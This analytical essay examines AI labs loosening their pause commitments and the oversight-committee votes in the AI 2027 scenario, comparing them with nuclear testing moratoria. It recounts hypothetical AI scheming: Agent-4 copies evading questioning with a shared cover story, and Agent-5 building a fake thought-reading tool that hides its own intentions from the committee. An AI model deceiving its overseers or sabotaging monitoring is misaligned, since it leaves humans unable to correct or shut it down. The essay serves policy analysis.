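Companies have also revised promises to pause before they had to keep them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Under its new policy, Anthropic envisaged a delay mainly if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody.

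OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to announce any relaxation publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable if the competitors would go ahead and be less careful. But a company is most likely to need a promise to pause when a competitor is close behind, which is when these exceptions would apply. Each company could also make the change without asking anyone outside.

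### What happens after each vote in AI 2027

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the slowdown vote gives OpenBrain's researchers time to question Agent-4. They take frozen copies of it from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies can't communicate, but they all use the same simple strategy of claiming that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. When the researchers, who are experts in the subject, press for details, the copies contradict one another. This gives OpenBrain's leaders enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, though AI 2027 says most people would have needed far less.

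Support for the slowdown then declines. The first safer model speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent. In February 2028, four months after the vote, the president chooses to race again.

In April some researchers beg for more time. The newest system, Safer-4, is far more intelligent than any human, and AIs wrote most of the tests and arguments meant to show that it is safe. OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. This is almost the same dispute as in October, but the researchers lose it, and AI 2027 mentions no committee vote. Things go well only because Safer-4 shares the goals its developers intended.

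In the race ending, the committee could still change its mind for about two months. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control, and people could probably still shut the AI down then. But Agent-5, which replaces Agent-4 in November, keeps the members from finding a reason to reconsider by building a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

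The committee also receives an offer from China's leader, who now fears misaligned AI himself. With DeepCent three months behind, he offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" In October they had argued that America couldn't stop because China was too close. If a small lead and a growing lead are both reasons to continue, no news about DeepCent could have persuaded them to stop.

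### Why decisions to go ahead last longer

A slowdown lasts only if the committee upholds it at every review. If a committee reviews a slowdown four times, with an 80% chance of upholding it each time, the chance that it lasts through all four reviews is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A decision to go ahead would be just as likely to be reversed if the committee could undo it at every review, but by the second or third review someone may already have dropped the bomb or built the next AI.

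Some decisions to go ahead cannot be undone once they are carried out, as at Hiroshima. But the United States could have stopped work on the hydrogen bomb at any time before November 1952, and could have stopped testing after that. Eisenhower considered a moratorium on testing in May 1954, after fallout from an American test had sickened Japanese fishermen and caused protests around the world. He gave up the idea in June, when his defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, opposed it.

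These political obstacles eventually weakened. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years from late 1958. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program, which had begun during the Second World War, and the government then destroyed its stocks. In both cases, leaders had years to see the consequences of the earlier decisions and reconsider them.

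The Oversight Committee has only weeks to reverse its vote, and the AI it needs to judge controls what it sees. This control depends on Agent-5 being able to fool everyone who checks it. If Agent-5 were a little less capable, or if people who didn't rely on it ran the monitoring, the vote to continue would be hard but not impossible to reverse, more like Truman's 1950 decision to develop the hydrogen bomb.

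The committee could also have put a time limit on its approval. If it had allowed OpenBrain to use Agent-4 for only four more weeks, the company would have needed a new majority in November, around the time Agent-5 was ready. The result might have been the same, since Agent-4 was being careful not to give the researchers any more evidence. But the researchers would have had one more chance to make their case while people could still turn the AI off. They would have needed to persuade only one of the six members who had voted to continue, because a 5–5 tie would not have been a majority.
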